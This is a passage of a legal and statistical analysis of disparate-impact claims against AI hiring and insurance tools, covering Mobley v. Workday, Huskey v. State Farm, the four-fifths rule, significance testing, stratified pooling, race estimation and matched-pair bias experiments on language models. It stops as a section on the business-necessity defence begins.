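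*Teal* applies well to automated screening. An employer whose model rejects too many applicants from one group cannot fix the problem by telling recruiters to favour that group among the applicants who pass, and that instruction would also invite a disparate treatment claim. A plaintiff can also use figures from the screening stage and ignore the final hires.

But the test in *Teal* was a pass-or-fail barrier. Powell pointed out that an employer could instead make the test result one part of a single overall decision, and then only that decision would need to satisfy the statute. *Teal* clearly covers a model that automatically rejects applicants, but it may not cover one that gives each applicant a score for a recruiter to weigh with everything else.

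### When a trained model is one practice

A defendant could argue that a screening model with 200 inputs is 200 practices, and that a plaintiff must identify which of them caused the disparity. The argument has some basis, because the elements are capable of separation in the sense that developers can remove an input, retrain the model and measure what changes.

However, the effects of removing inputs one at a time often don't add up to the effect of removing them together. Suppose the employer's model from the first section, which passed 50% of group A and 35% of group B, relies on both postcode and gaps in employment. Retraining without postcode cuts the 15-point disparity to 12, because the new model relies more on employment gaps. Retraining without employment gaps cuts it to 13, because the new model relies more on postcode. Retraining without either cuts it to 4. Removing the inputs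 separately reduces the disparity by 3 and 2 points, but removing both reduces it by 11, so no single figure gives the share that postcode caused.

There is also stronger legal authority than the exception for treating a model as one practice. Congress directed courts to a single interpretive memorandum on this part of the 1991 Act. Under the memorandum, functionally integrated components of one test or criterion may count as one practice. Its example is *Dothard v. Rawlinson* (1977), in which Alabama required prison guards to be at least 5 feet 2 inches tall and weigh at least 120 pounds, as a rough measure of strength. Together, the two rules excluded about 41% of women and under 1% of men. A model that combines its inputs into one score resembles that pair of rules. It also resembles an ordinary written test, and the plaintiffs in *Griggs* and *Teal* did not have to identify which test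 questions had caused them to fail.

Still, a plaintiff may prefer to challenge something narrower than the whole model. Causation is easier to show for the whole model, but the defendant can then justify the practice with evidence that the model as a whole predicts performance. Challenging one input makes that defense harder, but it also makes causation harder to show, because other inputs may produce the same disparity. The cut-off is a separate choice, usually made by the employer, so a vendor has a fair argument that it did not cause any disparity that a higher cut-off adds.

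### Models that change from customer to customer and month to month

Many vendors let each customer configure a product or train it on that customer's own staff. A court must then choose whether to treat the whole product or each version of it as the challenged practice, and that choice can decide the case. At pymetrics, the racial disparity was mild across all positions combined but breached the four-fifths (80%) threshold in about one in ten positions. A plaintiff who calls the whole system the practice must rely on the milder figure. If she treats each position's model as a separate practice, some of her figures are much stronger, but a court could see her claim as hundreds of small cases.

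Retraining can also make it harder to tie a disparity to a specific practice. A vendor that updates its model every quarter could say that the version that rejected a plaintiff in 2022 no longer exists. The plaintiff could instead challenge the training method, such as learning from an employer's current staff, which may stay the same while the model's parameters change. She would have to show that the method itself tends to produce the disparity, rather than that one version happened to do so.

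Anti-discrimination law can more easily reach a model that stays in use. In *Lewis v. City of Chicago* (2010), the city had graded a firefighters' test and then hired from the list of scores for years. The Supreme Court held unanimously that each round of hiring from the list could be a new violation, with its own deadline for complaints. By the same reasoning, an employer could commit a new violation each time it uses a model's scores to exclude people.

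*Teal* does not solve a problem that arises when models are used in sequence. Suppose an employer uses four tools in a row, one to search for candidates, one to grade CVs, one to score a video interview and one to rank the finalists, and each passes older applicants at 90% of the rate for younger ones. Each tool is above the four-fifths threshold, but the full sequence passes older applicants at about 66% of the rate for younger ones (0.9⁴), which is below it. Because the software logs every stage, the elements are easy to separate and the exception does not apply. The plaintiff therefore cannot rely on the figure for the whole sequence alone and has to show that a 90% ratio at one stage is itself a disparate impact. This is possible with a large enough sample, since four-fifths is only a rule of thumb.

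Disparate-impact doctrine still applies to the model when a human makes the final decision, because *Watson* covers human judgement too. But human involvement makes it harder to prove that the model caused the harm. A disparity in the grades harms nobody if recruiters never look at them, whereas the grade works much like a cut-off if recruiters open only the applications marked "strong". Title VII and the age statute both cover classifications that "tend to deprive" people of opportunities, so they should cover a grade that lowers an older applicant's chances without ruling the applicant out, provided there is evidence that it does.

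### One model at many employers

When many firms use the same model, an applicant who fails at one may fail at all of them. Suppose ten employers each pass 35% of applicants from group B. If their decisions are independent, the chance that all ten reject a given applicant from B is 0.65 to the tenth power, or about 1.3%. If all ten use one model with the same cut-off, and the applicant sends each the same CV, the chance is 65%. Each employer's selection rates are the same in both cases, so a court that examines one employer at a time will see the same ratio between groups.

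No disparate impact statute treats rejection by every employer as a separate violation. Each employer is responsible for its own practice, and none controls what the others buy. A suit against the vendor can reach the product they share if the court accepts the theory that the vendor is the employers' agent. The plaintiff must then persuade the court that a product used by thousands of companies is a single practice.

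### The "unified policy" in Mobley

That question has come up in *Mobley* through the rules on group lawsuits. In a class action, a few plaintiffs sue on behalf of many people, and the judgment binds all the members, though they may opt out if the suit is for damages. In a collective action under the age discrimination statute, each member must opt in. In both, a court has to certify that the members' claims belong together.

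The hardest precedent for the plaintiffs is *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011). About 1.5 million women alleged that Wal-Mart paid and promoted them less than men. The company had left those decisions largely to local managers. The Supreme Court held 5–4 that the women had no common question for a court to answer, because proving that one manager had misused his discretion would not prove that another had. The Court contrasted this with an employer that gives every applicant the same biased test, which a class can challenge together.

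A shared model looks more like the test, and Judge Lin used that comparison in May 2025. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) found that Mobley had substantially alleged a "unified policy", which was the use of Workday's AI recommendation system to "score, sort, rank, or screen applicants". The collective covers people aged 40 or over who applied through Workday's platform since 24 September 2020 and were "denied employment recommendations". To fall within that phrase, an applicant must meet three conditions:

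1. Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened the application.
2. The result was not a recommendation to hire.
3. The employer received that result, or Workday rejected the application automatically.

Workday argued that the policy could not be uniform because employers decide whether to switch on the AI features. The judge answered that the definition already excludes applicants to employers that left the features off, and applicants whom software sorted only by the employer's own criteria. Workday also argued that a feature's effect would depend on who already worked at each company. The judge replied that in nearly every large disparate impact case the effect varies across regions or divisions and is absent in some, and that statistics can still establish the net effect of a common policy. In her view, evidence common to everyone could show whether employers' preferences or Workday's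 algorithms drive any disparity.

These answers were sensible at that stage of the case. The judge applied a standard "loosely akin to a plausibility standard", and the only immediate effect was that applicants would be notified of the suit. According to KEYT, Workday told reporters that the ruling "relies on allegations, not evidence", which fairly describes preliminary certification.

The weak point is the phrase "AI recommendation system". Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026), from a law firm that defends employers, criticizes one of the opinions in the case for mostly using the phrase without defining it. The May 2025 order does describe particular tools, including Candidate Skills Match, which extracts skills from a job posting and a CV and reports the fit as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". But the court left the parties to work out which of these grades counts as a recommendation,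 and until they do, the exact membership of the collective can't be determined.

In 2024 Workday bought HiredScore, whose features also grade applicants. Workday told the judge that HiredScore was "a separate product, built on a wholly separate technology platform", according to PPC Land's *Workday faces bigger discrimination lawsuit*. In July 2025 the judge expanded the collective to include applicants whom HiredScore's features had screened, and HR Dive notes that she ordered Workday to list the customers that had enabled those features. Her ruling also made the claim of a single practice harder to defend.

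### The fight over certification

The plaintiffs asked on 14 September 2026 to proceed as a class action. According to the Black Information Network's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026), they argue that Workday trains its AI on information about employers' existing workforces and so reproduces existing biases, but Workday disputes this. If the plaintiffs can prove this, they will have shown that features that otherwise differ share a training method.

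On 10 November Workday opposed the proposed race, sex, age and disability classes and moved to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises both filings. Workday says two companies built the three challenged features and trained them on different data. The features are Candidate Skills Match; Spotlight, which measures how well an application matches a vacancy; and Fetch, which finds past applicants for recruiters. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) attributes Spotlight and Fetch to HiredScore.

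This is a good argument against treating the three features as one practice, but a weaker one against any group action, because the court could certify a separate group for each feature. An applicant whom Candidate Skills Match graded "low" raises the same question about that tool as everyone else it graded, regardless of who built Fetch.

Workday also argues that recruiters and hiring managers decide whom to reject, so a court could judge Workday's role only one job at a time. *Dukes* gives this argument some support, since recruiters at hundreds of companies may treat a grade differently. The plaintiffs can cite *McReynolds v. Merrill Lynch* (2012), in which Black brokers challenged company-wide rules on forming teams and distributing clients' accounts. Local staff used their own discretion within those rules, but the Seventh Circuit let the brokers proceed as a class on whether the rules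 themselves had a disparate impact. A court could treat a grade that every recruiter sees like those rules, although Merrill Lynch made its rules for a single company and Workday's features operate at many.

Two of Workday's arguments concern proof of causation. First, the plaintiffs' expert declined to give an opinion on causation, and did not analyse age because the data the plaintiffs obtained contain no ages. Second, the plaintiffs' own declarations describe the same outcomes, rejection or no response, at the 112 employers that had enabled a challenged feature and at nearly 500 that had not.

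The comparison of employers damages the argument that got Mobley past the motion to dismiss, which was that so many rejections through one platform suggested a common cause. Fewer than one in five of the employers in the declarations used the features. But the comparison is poor evidence that the features have no effect. A Workday witness put the 2024 totals at more than 356 million applications and 27 million offers, or about one offer for every 13 applications, so most people get rejection or silence from any employer. The declarations also come from people who say they were harmed. Detecting an age effect would require comparing older and younger applicants, both at employers that used the features and at those that didn't, and this comparison lacks the younger applicants.

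The expert's silence is more serious, though it may not be a reason to refuse certification. If the plaintiffs cannot prove that Candidate Skills Match caused a disparity for anyone, they fail on a question common to all of them. Judge Lin made the same point in 2025 about other difficulties of proof. Workday might be better off winning on the merits against the whole group, which would bind the members, than leaving 15,000 people to sue separately. However, Workday also argues that for the overwhelming majority of them "there is no evidence" that its AI scored them, and someone the AI never scored does not belong to the collective.

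Judge Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. Mills, writing on 25 November 2026, reported no ruling on either. The plaintiffs will then have to meet the stricter *Dukes* standard, which the preliminary order did not apply.

### Huskey v. State Farm

The homeowners suing State Farm have nearly the opposite problem. One company handles all the claims, so there is no question of whether hundreds of customers share a practice. But the homeowners have had to infer from the outside that software is causing the disparity.

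Jacqueline Huskey and Riian Wynn are Black homeowners whose claims for property damage went slowly. The US District Court for the Northern District of Illinois (2023) recounts that Wynn's claim took months longer than a neighbour's, needed more paperwork and produced less coverage. They also had a YouGov survey of about 800 State Farm policyholders in the Midwest, roughly 150 of them Black. Black respondents were 39% more likely to report having to submit extra paperwork and 20% more likely to have had to speak to the company's staff at least three times.

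A survey like this can show that Black customers wait longer and do more to get paid, but not whether the cause is a fraud model that flags too many of their claims, adjusters who distrust them, or differences in the kinds of damage people report. The original complaint in *Huskey v. State Farm Fire and Casualty Company* attributes the disparity to automated processing and machine-learning algorithms only "on information and belief", the phrase lawyers use for what they think is true but cannot yet prove.

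In September 2023 Judge Virginia Kendall let part of the suit against State Farm proceed, finding a plausible connection between the insurer's policy and the disparities, as Bloomberg Government's *State Farm Must Face Race Discrimination Suit Over Algorithms* (2023) reported. According to Simpson Thacher's *Illinois Court Dismisses Some But Not All Causes of Action Against Insurer* (2023), she relied on disparities across a large cross-section of homeowners, the use of algorithmic tools to automate claims, and an alleged causal link between the two.

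The judge dismissed part of the case. *Claims-handling Discrimination May Trigger FHA Liability* (Sampen, 2023) explains that the claim survived under only one section of the Fair Housing Act, which covers the terms of a sale or rental and services connected with it. Handling insurance claims could plausibly be such a service.

In January 2025 the court refused to compel State Farm to produce material the homeowners wanted and granted the company a protective order. The two sides were still gathering evidence on 19 February 2026, according to Haska and Younas's case summary, *Huskey v. State Farm Fire & Casualty Company* (2023). Judge Kendall's ruling shows that outsiders can plead causation based on a survey and a reasonable suspicion, but to prove it they will probably need claim files that record when the software intervened and what the adjusters did next.

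### Evidence that would show causation

The most direct evidence comes from comparing outcomes with and without the model. An employer could hide the model's grade from recruiters for a random half of applications. If older applicants reach interview less often, relative to younger ones, when recruiters see the grade, the grade is the cause, because applications were assigned to the two halves at random. Plaintiffs cannot order such an experiment, but they can ask for logs and replay old applications with the model's step removed.

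A replay raises a difficult question about what to compare the model with. Suppose recruiters advance 40% of younger applicants and 28% of older ones without the model, and 40% and 32% with it, so the model narrows the gap. Under *Teal*, a plaintiff could still challenge the model if it works as a barrier and passes older applicants at a lower rate, because the comparison is between groups at a single step, and the recruiters' worse record would not be a defence. A judge who read "robust causality" as requiring the defendant to have made matters worse would probably disagree.

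When nobody has run an experiment, an analyst can use staggered adoption instead, comparing employers that start using a tool with those that have not. Suppose a group of employers interview 15% of younger applicants and 12% of older ones before they switch on a grading tool, and 15% and 9% afterwards. Over the same months, employers without the tool stay at 15% and 12%. The gap has grown by three points only where the tool was in use. Workday has acknowledged that it can see which customers enabled AI features, so its records could support this kind of study if someone supplied the applicants' ages. The main weakness is that an employer may change something else when it buys the tool, such as the jobs it advertises, and the analyst would have to check for that.

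A change in the cut-off is an even simpler case. Suppose the imagined employer raises its cut-off from 0.5 to 0.6, and 600 applicants from group A and 420 from group B scored between the two. The number who pass falls from 3,000 to 2,400 in group A and from 1,400 to 980 in group B. The selection rates drop to 40% and 24.5%, and the ratio between them drops from 0.70 to about 0.61. Because the applicants and their scores are the same, the new cut-off accounts for the whole change, and the plaintiff can show this without knowing how the model works.

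## Proving the disparity with statistics

Once a plaintiff has identified a practice, she must show that a protected group does worse under it by more than chance would explain. Title VII does not specify how large the gap must be or how to measure it. Courts and agencies have mostly used the four-fifths rule, which measures the size of the gap between selection rates, and significance tests, which estimate how often chance alone would produce a gap at least that large. The two can give conflicting results when the number of people screened is very small or very large. Both situations can arise with a single AI hiring model, which may screen a few dozen people for one employer and several million across all its vendor's customers.

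### The four-fifths rule

Federal agencies wrote differing guidelines on pre-employment tests after 1964, but in 1978 four of them, including the EEOC and the Justice Department, agreed on a single text, the Uniform Guidelines. Under the version in the EEOC's regulations (EEOC, 2024), the agencies generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact, the Guidelines' term for disparate impact, if it is below four-fifths of the highest group's rate. The EEOC plans to rescind its interpretive parts of the Guidelines and had projected a final rule for November 2026, according to the National Law Review.

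Suppose a model advances 300 of 1,000 applicants in group A and 100 of 500 in group B. The selection rates are 30% and 20%, and their ratio is 0.67, well below 0.8. If group B had advanced at group A's rate, 50 more of its applicants would have advanced.

The Guidelines do not treat 80% as a firm line. A smaller gap can count as adverse impact if it is significant "in both statistical and practical terms", and a larger one may not if the numbers involved are small or a recruiting drive has brought in an unusual set of applicants. The Guidelines do not apply to age or disability law, so the 80% rule has no official standing in the age claims that make up most of *Mobley*.

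Failing the four-fifths rule, with a selection-rate ratio below 0.8, is neither necessary nor sufficient for a prima facie case. Software developers often treat the rule as the legal test, but *Limitations of the “Four-Fifths Rule” and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness* (Raghavan and Kim, 2026) shows that this is a mistake. The Supreme Court remarked in *Watson* that the rule was no more than a rule of thumb for courts, and federal appeals courts have refused to treat it as decisive. The EEOC took the same position in *Title VII and AI* (2023), its since-withdrawn document on automated selection tools.

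The ratio used in the four-fifths rule can also give odd results. Raghavan and Kim compare an employer that hires 2% of white applicants and 1.5% of Black applicants with one that hires 90% and 73%. The first employer fails the rule with a ratio of 0.75, although the gap is only half a percentage point, while the second passes at 0.81 with a gap of 17 points. The result can also depend on whether one counts successes or failures. If 99.5% of one group and 98% of another pass a test, the ratio of pass rates is 0.98, yet the second group fails four times as often.

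### Two standard deviations

The significance test came into discrimination law through *Castaneda v. Partida* (1977), a case about grand juries. Rodrigo Partida, who had been convicted of a crime in Hidalgo County, Texas, argued that the county kept Mexican-Americans off its grand juries. The Supreme Court noted that Mexican-Americans made up 79.1% of the population but only 39% of the people summoned over eleven years. Of the 870 people summoned, 339 were Mexican-American, while a random draw would have produced about 688. The shortfall was about 29 standard deviations, where a standard deviation is the typical amount by which a random draw misses the expected number. The Court said in a footnote that a gap of more than "two or three standard deviations" would make a social scientist doubt that the draw was random.

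*Castaneda* was a constitutional case about intentional discrimination, but the Court used the same arithmetic a few months later in a Title VII case, *Hazelwood School District v. United States*. Courts have since settled on roughly two standard deviations as the threshold. If a practice makes no difference between groups, chance produces a gap larger than 1.96 standard deviations, in either direction, about 5% of the time.

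For two selection rates the calculation is:

z = (a − b) / √[ p(1 − p)(1/m + 1/n) ]

In this formula, a and b are the two groups' selection rates, m and n are their numbers of applicants, and p is the selection rate for all applicants. The denominator is the standard deviation of the gap, so z is the size of the gap in standard deviations. In the example, the model advanced 400 of 1,500 people, so p is about 0.267 and the denominator is 0.0242. Dividing the gap of 0.10 by 0.0242 gives a z of about 4.1. A gap that large would occur by chance about once in 27,000 tries.

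That figure is the probability of such a gap if the model treats the groups alike. It is easy to mistake for the probability that the model treats them alike. It also doesn't show why the groups differ.

Some judges have required a larger disparity than the usual threshold. In *Paige v. California*, a dispute over promotions in the California Highway Patrol, the trial court dismissed a disparity of 2.18 standard deviations as insignificant. The Ninth Circuit held in 2007 that this was an error because both sides' experts had accepted 1.96 as the threshold.

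### Small employers and very large systems

Changing nothing but the number of applicants can reverse the verdict of the significance test, and with enough applicants even a tiny gap passes it:

| Applicants in A and B | Selection rates | Ratio | z | Below four-fifths? | Above two standard deviations? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 and 50 | 30% and 20% | 0.67 | 1.3 | Yes | No |
| 1,000 and 500 | 30% and 20% | 0.67 | 4.1 | Yes | Yes |
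| 1,000,000 and 500,000 | 30% and 29.5% | 0.98 | 6.3 | No | Yes |

In the top row the model may be just as harmful as in the middle one, but the plaintiff can't prove it. If the true rates are 30% and 20%, samples of 100 and 50 applicants will yield a significant result only about one time in four. She would need roughly 225 and 113 applicants for the same rates to reach 1.96. The chance of detecting a real difference is called the power of a test, and the National Academies' *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* (2025), written for judges, lists it among the points to check. A court would therefore be wrong to treat a result that is "not significant" here as evidence that the model is fair.

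The four-fifths rule is no more reliable with small samples. *Modeling the Behavior of the 4/5ths Rule for Determining Adverse Impact* (Roth, Bobko and Switzer, 2006) reports simulations in which the rule often signalled adverse impact even though the underlying groups did not differ. With 100 applicants in group A and 50 in group B, B's selection rate would fall below four-fifths of A's more than a fifth of the time, even if the model gave both groups the same 26.7% chance of selection.

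At the new scale shown in the bottom row, any gap above about 0.16 of a percentage point is statistically significant, and hardly any real system treats two groups that evenly. A vendor's records will therefore nearly always show a significant disparity for some group, including groups that nobody thinks of as disadvantaged. Because statistical significance no longer distinguishes serious cases from trivial ones, the dispute shifts to practical significance, meaning whether the gap is big enough to matter.

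Courts disagree about whether a plaintiff must show practical significance as well as statistical significance. Chien and colleagues report that courts generally require both, while Raghavan and Kim say only that some courts ask about practical significance. Raghavan and Kim are right. In *Waisome v. Port Authority* (1991), the Second Circuit considered a police promotion exam on which Black candidates' pass rate was about 87% of white candidates'. The gap was 2.68 standard deviations but would have lost statistical significance if two more Black candidates had passed, and the court found no disparate impact from that exam. In *Jones v. City of Boston* (2014), the First Circuit considered a police department's hair test for drugs, which over 99% of white officers and over 98% of Black officers passed. The court held that statistical significance was enough under Title VII, without a separate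 showing of practical significance.

A plaintiff with the bottom row's figures would much rather sue in the First Circuit than the Second. If group B had advanced at A's rate, 2,500 more of its applicants would have gone through. That is a lot of people but only half a percent of B's applicants, and a judge could reasonably emphasise either number. The *Watson* plurality wanted disparities "sufficiently substantial" to suggest that the practice caused them, and a defendant will argue that a ratio of 0.98 does not meet that standard. If the First Circuit's view prevails, large vendors will have to justify almost everything they sell. Under the Second Circuit's view, judges will have to choose a minimum size for the gap with little guidance, and may well return to the four-fifths rule.

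A large sample can also contain less evidence than its size suggests. The formula assumes that each result is independent, but a vendor's records count applications, and people like Mobley have each sent over a hundred. Suppose the 1,500 applications in the middle row came from 150 people who each applied ten times, and the model gave each person the same answer every time. There are then only 150 independent results, and z drops from 4.1 to 1.3. A careful expert groups the applications by person before testing.

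### How pooling can create or hide a disparity

A plaintiff suing a vendor will want to combine the figures from all the vendor's customers. Borhani (2025), in *Workday Case Shows Auditing AI Hiring Tools Is Crucial*, warns that badly combined data can show a disparity that does not exist. He cites a well-known study of graduate admissions at Berkeley in 1973. The university admitted about 44% of the men who applied and 35% of the women, but the figures for individual departments showed little sign of bias against women. Women had applied more often than men to departments that rejected most applicants of either sex.

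The same thing could happen with a hiring tool. Employer X receives applications from 900 people in group A and 100 in group B, and the tool advances 40% of each group. Employer Y, which has far fewer vacancies, receives 100 from A and 900 from B, and the tool advances 10% of each. Neither employer's rates differ by group, but when the results are pooled, 370 of 1,000 applicants from A advance (37%) and only 130 of 1,000 from B (13%). The ratio of these rates is 0.35, and z is about 12. The pooled rates differ only because B applied mostly to the employer with fewer openings.

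Refusing to pool data can be just as misleading. If 100 employers use the same tool and each has the small sample from the table, with 100 applicants from A selected at 30% and 50 from B at 20%, each employer's z is 1.3. Each can then tell a court that its gap might be due to chance. But pooling the 10,000 applicants from A and 5,000 from B gives a z of about 13, so chance is very unlikely to explain the same gap at all 100 employers.

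Stratified analysis deals with both problems. The analyst compares A with B only within each employer (or better, within each job posting) and then adds up the results. The usual version, the Mantel-Haenszel test, has three steps:

1. For each employer, work out how many people from B would have advanced if B had advanced at the employer's overall rate.
2. Subtract the number who did advance, and add these shortfalls across employers.
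3. Divide the total by the standard deviation that chance would give it.

At employer X, the tool advanced 400 of 1,000 applicants. B made up a tenth of the applicants, so 40 people from B would be expected to advance, and 40 did. At Y, 90 would be expected to advance, and 90 did. The total shortfall is zero, so the false disparity is gone. Each of the hundred employers advanced 40 of its 150 applicants. A third of the applicants came from B, so 13.3 people from B would be expected to advance at each employer, but only 10 did. The shortfalls add up to about 333 people. The standard deviation of that total under chance alone is about 26, so z is again about 13.

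When one employer's numbers are too small to be reliable, the Uniform Guidelines allow evidence of how the same procedure performed "in similar circumstances elsewhere". A small company that bought a popular model could therefore have other customers' results used against it if it used the model in the same way they did.

But a stratified total can also hide differences between employers. If the tool left B 3.3 people short at each of fifty employers and 3.3 people over at each of the other fifty, the differences would cancel and z would be zero, although the first fifty employers might each have a problem. Similar cancellation may explain the mild overall figures at pymetrics. An expert should report the spread across employers as well as the total. In a case about the net effect of a common policy, such as *Mobley*, the defendant will probably be the one to emphasize the spread.

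Regression extends the idea to many factors at once, comparing people who are alike in income, experience and any other factors the analyst includes. New York's financial regulator used it to investigate complaints that the Apple Card gave women less credit, and found no unlawful discrimination, as Chien and colleagues recount. The choice of factors can determine the result. A scoring model's output depends only on its inputs, so an analyst who controls fully for all of them will find no remaining difference between groups, even if one group scores much worse overall. If the complaint is that a model relies on postcode, comparing only people with the same postcode hides the effect at issue. Controlling for the job someone applied for doesn't raise this problem, because the model does not determine which job that is.

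### Choosing whom to compare

In *Hazelwood School District v. United States* (1977), the strength of the statistical evidence depended on which labour market was used for comparison. The federal government accused a school district outside St. Louis of discriminating against Black teachers, who made up 15 of its 405 new hires (3.7%) over two years. Black teachers were 15.4% of teachers in the city and county together, but 5.7% in the county alone. The district argued that the city should be excluded because the city's school district tried to keep its own staff half Black. The shortfall in Black hires is about 6.5 standard deviations using the first figure and 1.7 using the second. The Supreme Court sent the case back for the trial court to decide which labour market to use.

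A plaintiff challenging a screening model can usually avoid that argument by comparing the people who applied, but applicants are not always the right pool. Suppose the job in the main example required a nursing licence, and the model correctly rejected the 50 applicants from A and 150 from B who lacked one. It advanced 300 of the 950 licensed applicants from A and 100 of the 350 from B. The ratio of selection rates is 0.90 and z is about 1.0, so most of the disparity came from the licence requirement. The plaintiff could challenge that requirement instead, but it is a different practice with its own justification.

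Data from real applicants can also understate a disparity. If a company's reputation or advertising has put off most older people, those who still apply may be unusually strong candidates, and the model's results for them will look better than they would for a typical group of older people. The Guidelines partly address this by allowing a smaller gap to count where the employer has discouraged applicants disproportionately by race, sex or ethnic group.

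Age raises the question of where to divide the groups. The federal statute protects everyone aged 40 or over, so the obvious comparison is between them and people under 40. Suppose a model advances 30% of 1,000 applicants under 40, 34% of 700 in their forties, and 20% of 300 aged 50 or over. It advances 29.8% of all the protected applicants, which is 0.99 times the rate for those under 40. But the rate for applicants aged 50 or over is only 0.63 times the rate for everyone younger.

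In *Karlo v. Pittsburgh Glass Works* (2017), the Third Circuit allowed that narrower comparison. The company had laid off about a hundred salaried workers, and the plaintiffs claimed that the layoffs disproportionately affected those over 50. Relying on *Teal*, the court reasoned that the statute protects individuals from age discrimination, so good results for people in their forties could not excuse harm to people in their fifties. Three other appeals courts had rejected such claims, partly from concern that plaintiffs could always find some age band that did badly. The reading of the statute in *Karlo* is more persuasive, and it could matter a great deal in *Mobley*. If Workday's features mainly disadvantage people in their sixties, comparing everyone 40 and over with younger applicants may show very little disparity.

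It is still fair to worry about experts searching for a bad age band, because twenty independent tests of an unbiased system at the 5% threshold have a 64% chance of producing at least one "significant" result. The Bonferroni correction addresses this by dividing the threshold by the number of tests. The trial judge in *Karlo* excluded the plaintiffs' expert partly because he had not adjusted for testing several age bands, but the Third Circuit held that she had applied too strict a standard and told her to reconsider. Trained models make this kind of searching easier, since an analyst can use a vendor's logs to test thousands of positions. The pymetrics researchers found serious racial gaps in roughly 185 of 1,746 positions. If each position involved a single comparison, chance alone would produce about 87 significant gaps, in both directions and of any size, so chance is unlikely to explain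 the whole pattern, though it could easily explain the gaps in some individual positions.

Testing for disparities by race and by sex separately can also hide a disparity affecting a group defined by both. Suppose equal numbers of white men, white women, Black men and Black women apply, and a model advances 30%, 36%, 36% and 20% of them, respectively. By race, the rates are 33% for white applicants and 28% for Black applicants. By sex, they are 33% for men and 28% for women. Both ratios are 0.85, but Black women advance at only 0.56 of the highest group's rate. The Uniform Guidelines ask employers to keep records by sex and by race, but not by the two combined, so those records would not show this disparity. A federal trial court refused in 1976 to let Black women at General Motors sue as a distinct group, but the Fifth Circuit accepted Black women as a distinct group in *Jefferies v. Harris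 County Community Action Association* (1980), a case about intentional discrimination. The reasoning in *Karlo* supports the same approach for disparate impact, though there is little direct authority.

### Inferring race from names and addresses

These calculations all require knowing who belongs to which group, and often nobody has recorded that. Lenders generally may not ask about race outside the mortgage market. Chien and colleagues note that in a suit over Allstate's use of credit scores to set insurance premiums, the insurer kept no record of its policyholders' race, so the parties could not identify the affected customers to notify them of the settlement.

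When data on race is missing, analysts estimate it, most often with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which combines census data on surnames with data on where people live. Suppose people with a certain surname are equally likely to be Black or white, and a Black American is four times as likely as a white American to live in a particular neighbourhood. BISG would then estimate an 80% chance that someone with that surname in that neighbourhood is Black. The Justice Department's settlement with Meta relied on a privacy-protecting version of BISG to measure who saw housing advertisements.

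The estimates are often wrong about individuals. Random errors mix members of the two groups together, which makes a disparity look smaller than it is and favours the defendant. In the earlier example of 1,000 applicants from group A and 500 from group B, if the method labels 10% of group A as B and 20% of group B as A, regardless of whether the model advanced them, each labelled group keeps its original size but the selection rates become 29% and 22%. The ratio rises from 0.67 to 0.76, and z falls from 4.1 to 2.9.

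The mistakes are systematic. BISG is likely to label a Black applicant as white if she has a common surname and lives in a mostly white neighbourhood. If such applicants also have the work histories or credit records that the model scores highly, the method removes successful people from the group it labels Black and exaggerates the disparity. An expert can reduce the problem by using the probabilities instead of assigning everyone to their most likely group, and by checking the estimates against a sample of people who have stated their race. A court should see that check before relying on the figures. Names and addresses are poor evidence of disability, and graduation dates are a better guide to age.

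### Experiments on screening models

Researchers who cannot get an employer's records can test a model directly. Borhani describes two designs. A replay test reruns old applications through the system with the candidate's race, sex or age changed. A matched-pair test submits invented CVs that are identical except for a sign of group membership, usually a name. Economists have used matched pairs for decades to study human recruiters, and language models make the method cheap enough to repeat hundreds of thousands of times.

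In *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models* (2025), An, Huang and colleagues had five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, score about 361,000 CVs with randomly assigned names for entry-level jobs. The models gave women higher scores than men with similar experience, education and skills, and many gave lower scores to Black men. The researchers estimated that these differences would change a candidate's chance of being hired by roughly one to three percentage points at a given cut-off. If the selection rate is 30%, losing three points lowers it to 27%, a ratio of 0.90. That ratio passes the four-fifths rule, but the difference would be highly statistically significant in data pooled across a vendor's customers.

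In *Gender and Positional Biases in LLM-Based Hiring Decisions*, Rozado (2025) had 22 models choose between paired CVs for 70 professions. He gave one CV in each pair a man's name and the other a woman's, then swapped the names. Across 30,800 choices, the models picked the woman 56.9% of the time and the man 43.1%, so men were selected at 0.76 times the rate of women. Forcing a choice between two near-equal candidates turns a slight preference into a visible gap, so the larger effect here need not mean that these models were more biased than those that scored CVs one by one. Because the format of the choice affects the result so much, as it also did in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, a plaintiff has to test the tool with the settings and instructions the employer used. A general result about a language model, especially a model that vendors have since replaced, is only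 a reason to investigate.

Human review may do less to correct such preferences than employers hope. For *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson, Sim and colleagues asked 528 people to choose candidates for 16 occupations with the help of simulated AI recommendations. Without recommendations, or with unbiased ones, people selected racial groups at equal rates. When the recommendations favoured one group, people favoured it too, up to 90% of the time. Because the researchers designed the biased recommendations, the experiment is evidence about reviewers, not about any product on the market. It helps a plaintiff answer the argument that a recruiter always made the final decision.

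If a well-designed matched-pair test produces different scores, it is strong evidence in court that the model is responding to the name or to what the name suggests, because everything else in the pair is the same. That evidence can support a claim of disparate treatment as well as disparate impact. Similarly, the National Law Review's *Federal Enforcement of Disparate Impact Is Receding* (2026) notes that statistics on real outcomes can serve as circumstantial evidence of intent when an employer cannot explain them. Still, a model's response to a name does not by itself prove that the employer knew of it or wanted it.

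Testing a model with invented CVs is not enough to prove disparate impact, because the plaintiff has to show what happened to real people. Invented CVs are identical in ways that real ones are not, and an employer may remove names before running CVs through the model. The test could therefore show a large disparity even if the effect on actual applicants is close to zero.

A clean result proves even less. Borhani recommends these tests to employers that want to show their systems are impartial, and they can help an employer find a model whose scores change with applicants' names. But if a model has no field for race, changing the race recorded in an old application cannot change its score. The model will pass the replay test, but it may still reject far more Black applicants by relying on proxies for race. Only the selection rates of real applicants would show that disparity.

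## The business-necessity defence and predictive accuracy

Once a plaintiff has proved that a practice causes a disparity, the employer has to show that the practice is job related and consistent with business necessity. An employer that uses a trained model will usually answer that people with high scores do better at the job. Whether that is enough depends on how strictly the court reads "necessity" and on what the developer trained the model to predict.

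### How strict the standard is

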